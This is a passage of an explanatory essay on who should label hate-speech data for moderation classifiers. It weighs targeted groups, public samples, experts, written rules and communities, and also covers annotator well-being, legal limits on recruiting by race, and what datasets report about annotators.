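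If the reason for flagging text is that it harms people, the right annotators are the people who would encounter it, such as Black users of the platform, because they know best how much a post hurts. But a more hurtful post isn't always more racist. An accurate report of a lynching may distress readers more than a sly insult does. Moderation can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. A Black user who writes in African American English (AAE) may suffer from racist posts, and a classifier may also mistake her dialect for abuse and remove her own posts. Flagging more posts to reduce the first harm can make the second worse.

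The argument that targets deserve a say in labeling is based on fairness, so it holds even if they know no more than anyone else. It requires labelers who can speak for the group, such as a random sample of its members or delegates they have chosen, rather than six crowdworkers who happen to be Black. By the same principle, people whose posts might be removed also deserve a say.

These reasons can lead to very different choices of annotator when a code word is new. Suppose extremists invent a term for Black people that only a few researchers who monitor their forums understand. Choosing annotators for their knowledge would mean choosing the researchers, even if all of them are white. Choosing people because the term harms them would leave nobody to choose yet, if Black readers who see it take it for nonsense. Choosing annotators for fairness would mean choosing Black people, but the researchers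 would have to explain the term to them first.

### A representative sample of the public

A moderation system limits what everyone on a platform can say and read. If people who live under a rule have an equal claim to shape it, a random sample of the public seems the fairest source of labels, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

When a public sample labels text by majority vote, a minority can be outvoted on every post about itself. Fleisig and colleagues similarly object to simply averaging ratings because people are not equally well informed and are not equally affected by a model's mistakes. Supporters of public sampling can answer that democracies also protect minorities from majorities. For example, a team could refuse to label a post harmless if a third of any racial group in the sample considered it hateful. This would help, but it would give some people's votes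 more power than others', and equal power was the main attraction of a public sample.

Using a public sample to label posts is also expensive. It takes about 385 raters to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of people who find a post hateful, so a training set of 10,000 posts would need nearly four million ratings. A public sample is affordable for a few hundred test posts, or for a survey about what a platform's rules should be, but rarely for a training set.

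### Trained experts

Someone may need to know a dialect, some history and the latest extremist slang to recognise a racist post. Most people lack at least one of these, so it seems sensible to use annotators who have studied the subject.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a biopsy can show that a doctor was wrong, but no equivalent test exists for an expert on racism. The activists in Waseem's study, for example, may have agreed with one another only because they shared a definition. Experts can also misjudge other readers. Munir and colleagues cite research in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much of a simplified text people with intellectual disabilities would understand.

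However, many of the smaller questions involved in labeling a post do have answers. An expert can find out whether the writer is quoting someone, what a slang term means, and whether a phrase circulates on white supremacist forums. Other people can then use those facts to judge the post.

Experts can also discuss difficult posts. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech reached 71% in research on conflict zones, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve such disagreement. Discussion can bring out facts that some annotators missed, but people may also give in to a senior or confident colleague. A team can check for this by keeping both the original and final labels.

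### Anyone with a precise written rule

People should be able to find out what a platform forbids before they post, and decisions about their posts should not depend on which moderator reviews them. Detailed guidelines help with both. If the guidelines also make annotators agree as closely as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, it matters much less who applies them.

If the people who write a labelling rule overlook a coded insult, annotators who follow the rule will miss it too, and their high agreement will make the wrong label look reliable. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rule can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it, but reply that outsiders can read a written rule and challenge it. This is an advantage over the unstated opinions of five crowdworkers, provided that the platform publishes the full rule and is willing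 to change it.

How a question is worded can also affect how strict the labels are. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aparna Balagopalan's team, which used tasks such as judging clothes against a dress code. People were less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say it had the features the rule prohibited. An annotator might therefore agree that a post compares a racial group to animals but hesitate to say it violates a ban on such comparisons. A classifier trained on answers to the factual question could remove posts that people would have allowed.

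Few research datasets are suitable for enforcing a platform's rules. In *HatePRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) examined 38 papers that introduced hate-speech datasets and found that only three referred to a platform's own rules. Labels can also go out of date when the rules change. *Web(er) of Hate* gives the example of Meta and X, which have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech.

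### The community where the text appears

The meaning of a remark often depends on where someone posts it. Regular members of a forum know its running jokes and who is friends with whom, and they have to live with the results of moderation. Munir and colleagues describe Wikibench, a tool that lets communities label data and argue about unclear cases in discussion threads.

However, some communities are hostile. Users of a white supremacist forum would probably rate many of its posts as harmless, and the people they had driven away would have no say. Ordinary communities can also be unfair. In Lee's research, neighbours disproportionately flagged descriptions of racism.

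A reasonable compromise is to let communities decide matters that mainly affect their own members, such as swearing or the use of a reclaimed word among friends. Platform-wide rules would still cover attacks on other people. This leaves some hard cases, because members may consider a joke about an outside group harmless, but people in that group may see it if someone shares it elsewhere.

### Costs to annotators

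Reading abuse for hours can be distressing, and a Black annotator who labels racist posts is reading abuse about people like herself. Relying on the targets of abuse to label it therefore gives some of the most unpleasant work to the people moderation is meant to protect. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this may be an undue burden, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve the group any better.

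*Web(er) of Hate* surveyed 135 datasets and found only nine papers that discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. The precautions in those papers included letting people leave at any time, offering mental health support and checking in regularly.

Methods that draw on annotators' personal experience are even more demanding. In *Activating the Annotator*, several participants described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The typical session took 51 minutes with the guided conversation and 44 without it. The paper argues that teams should count this emotional labour as a burden on workers. Paying for the extra minutes does not compensate for the distress of recalling bad memories. Munir and colleagues add that annotators should be able to refuse a task without getting a worse rating or losing future work.

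A team can also reduce the amount of abuse each person reads. If 100 Black annotators split 10,000 posts so that each post gets five ratings, each annotator rates 500 posts. If other annotators first set aside 9,000 posts that look clearly harmless or clearly hateful, each Black annotator rates only 50. But a coded insult can look harmless to people who don't know the code, so Black annotators would still need to check a random sample of the posts that others judged harmless.

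Even willing annotators can be hard to keep. Chance and colleagues hoped for 45 annotators and received 54 responses to their screening survey, but only 21 people finished the task. Dropouts add to the risk that the ratings will leave out the people slurs hurt most.

When only one or two members of a group rate a post, their ratings stand in for the whole group's. The wording of the question can make this worse. Suvarna and colleagues, for example, had insiders answer for their whole group. Asking "How does this post affect you?" would avoid that, but researchers would still need enough annotators to show how opinions vary within the group. Finding them is hardest for small groups. Suvarna and colleagues chose eight of the 13 groups in their source material, partly because Prolific had plenty of annotators from those eight. If only members of the targeted group label posts, posts about the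 smallest groups could go unlabeled.

Publishing details about annotators can also reveal who they are. The appendix to *ToxiREX* lists the language, experience of abuse, and degree programme or job of each of its 17 annotators, many of them students. Another table covers age, gender, politics, religion and sexual orientation. A classmate who knew that a student had worked on the project might recognise her in the tables and learn things she had kept private. European Union law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A small project could publish only totals and share individual records with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

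### Recruiting by race

A company in the United States would take a legal risk if it offered labelling jobs only to Black people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to hire by race. Its exception for genuine job requirements covers religion, sex and national origin, but not race. Many annotators are contractors rather than employees, but another federal law, Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in contracts. It is less clear how these laws apply to a study that pays participants of only one race. Other countries have different rules.

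A safer approach is to open the work to everyone and select people for knowledge they can demonstrate, such as understanding AAE or recognising coded insults. The team can also invite annotators to state their race and use the answers only to analyse or weight the ratings. Selecting for knowledge fits the argument that targets of hate speech know more about it, but does little to address the view that Black people are owed a say, because the panel could still be mostly white.

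### Screening out racist beliefs

Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts, so a team hiring annotators might consider giving candidates the Modern Racism Scale and rejecting high scorers.

Excluding people with racist beliefs from a survey of public opinion would be a mistake. They are part of the public, and without them the public would look more sensitive to racism than it is.

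When annotators have to apply a rule, rejecting people who ignore it removes error. A team can find these people more directly by asking candidates to label test posts than by screening for beliefs. It would then keep or reject candidates based on whether they follow the rule, regardless of whether their beliefs are racist or admirable.

Screening by belief would also make the group of annotators less conservative. In the 15-post study, scores on the scale correlated with conservatism at 0.703. If both follow bell curves, a team that rejected the highest-scoring quarter of candidates would reject about half of those one standard deviation more conservative than average, but only about 3% of those equally far to the left. Not all of the rejected conservatives would be hostile towards Black people.

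Supporters of screening could reply that some political beliefs are relevant to the job, since a person who thinks discrimination is over has a reason to explain away each new example. That is a fair point about ambiguous posts, but those are also the posts where the choice of annotators most affects the result. Test posts can reflect a political view too, because someone has to write the correct answers, but critics can read each post and answer and dispute specific ones. A belief questionnaire is also easy to cheat on, since most candidates can guess which answers will get them the work.

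### One post, three uses

One tweet in Larimore and colleagues' dataset describes passing a "big black dude" who was grinding up weed while driving a truck with a children's bouncy house. It ends with "you do you dawg". One reader might take this as friendly amusement at an odd sight, while another might see the stereotype of Black men as drug users and wonder why the writer mentioned the man's race and size.

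**Enforcing a platform rule.** Suppose a platform bans posts that portray a racial group as criminal. The rule should specify whether a tweet that tells a story about one man counts as portraying a group. If describing an individual isn't enough under the rule, trained annotators of any race should be able to agree that the tweet can stay. Without that guidance, they will fall back on their own opinions.

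Black users, experts and a sample of the public would be more useful earlier, when the platform is writing the rule and choosing examples to illustrate it. If most Black users objected to tweets like this one, the platform would have a good reason to reconsider the rule, but not to punish the writer of a tweet that didn't break it. Members of the forum where the tweet appeared could explain a private joke, but a rule for the whole platform shouldn't depend on whether they found it funny.

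A researcher who wants to know how the tweet affects Black readers has to ask Black readers, preferably ones who use the site. If 30 out of 100 say it demeans them, the estimate is 30%, give or take nine points. A majority vote would label the tweet harmless and hide that result. A panel of five would be too small, because even if 30% of Black readers objected, there is a 17% chance that nobody on the panel would.

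A public sample could show whether other people underestimate the harm, and experts could help explain why some readers object, but neither can replace the ratings of Black readers. A written rule would matter less here, since it would be used to keep the question the same for everyone, not to tell people how they feel.

When a filter only decides what one user sees, her own preference should usually settle whether a tweet is hidden. A Black user may enjoy a tweet that a white user may want hidden, and neither needs a panel to agree. Her past choices would guide the filter better than her race, just as annotators' earlier ratings predict their new ones better than demographics do.

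Fleisig and colleagues caution that personalisation may not solve the problem, because some preferences are harmful. A person could ask for a feed full of racist posts, or for one that hides every report of racism. A personal filter also doesn't protect other people who see the tweet, so a platform would still need a rule about what anyone may post.

### What datasets should report, and what they do report

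Users of a dataset need to know enough about its annotators to judge whether the labels suit their purpose. Larimore and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' demographics so that readers can see whose interpretations the labels reflect. Teams labeling hate speech should also consider asking about politics, relevant attitudes and experience of abuse, since these can matter more than race. They should distinguish annotators who have been targets of abuse from those who have witnessed it.

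Fleisig and colleagues recommend documenting how a team selected its annotators, whom it excluded and how many posts each person labelled. The post counts are easy to overlook. Suppose a team has ten Black and ten white annotators, and each Black annotator labels 50 posts while each white annotator labels 950. Black annotators then make up half the team but supply only 5% of the labels.

Exclusions can matter just as much. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments removed minority groups while preparing the data because the groups were small. A dataset should also include the exact question, the guidelines, what annotators knew about the purpose of the task, and the dates of annotation. Where privacy allows, it should include the individual ratings too, as Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend.

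Most hate-speech datasets provide much less. The table shows how many of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report each kind of information.

| Information about annotators | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 | 24% |
| Gender | 33 | 24% |
| Language | 32 | 24% |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 | 12% |
| Experience with the subject, social media or online abuse | 7 | 5% |
| Political leanings | 3 | 2% |

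The survey's count of 78 datasets without annotator demographics may be slightly too high, because it includes the Berkeley corpus. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), that corpus provides annotators' education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and whether they are parents. The survey's count may be based on the corpus's original paper rather than its data files. Kumar's dataset is similarly detailed and also includes income and the importance of religion.

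Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found information about individual annotators in the Sap team's data and both DICES datasets, which Google researchers helped create. So at least one large AI developer has published such details for research data. Those details don't show who labels the data for Google's commercial products, and *Web(er) of Hate* says its sample may not represent private datasets.

Platforms' public policies give only a rough idea of who moderates posts. Rizwan and colleagues studied 14 platforms and listed five as having demographically diverse moderators: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, ShareChat and YouTube. A user who knows that a platform's moderators are diverse still doesn't know how many of them understand African American English, or whether any of those people labelled the posts used to train its classifier.
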